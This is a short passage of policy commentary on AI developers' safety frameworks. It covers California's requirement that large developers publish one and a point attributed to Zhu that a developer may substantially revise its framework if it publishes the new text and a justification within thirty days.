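The safety frameworks are the most promising place to look for a binding effect. California's law requires large developers to publish one, and legislators might not have thought of that duty if companies had not already been writing them. But Zhu points out that a developer may still change its framework substantially if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days.
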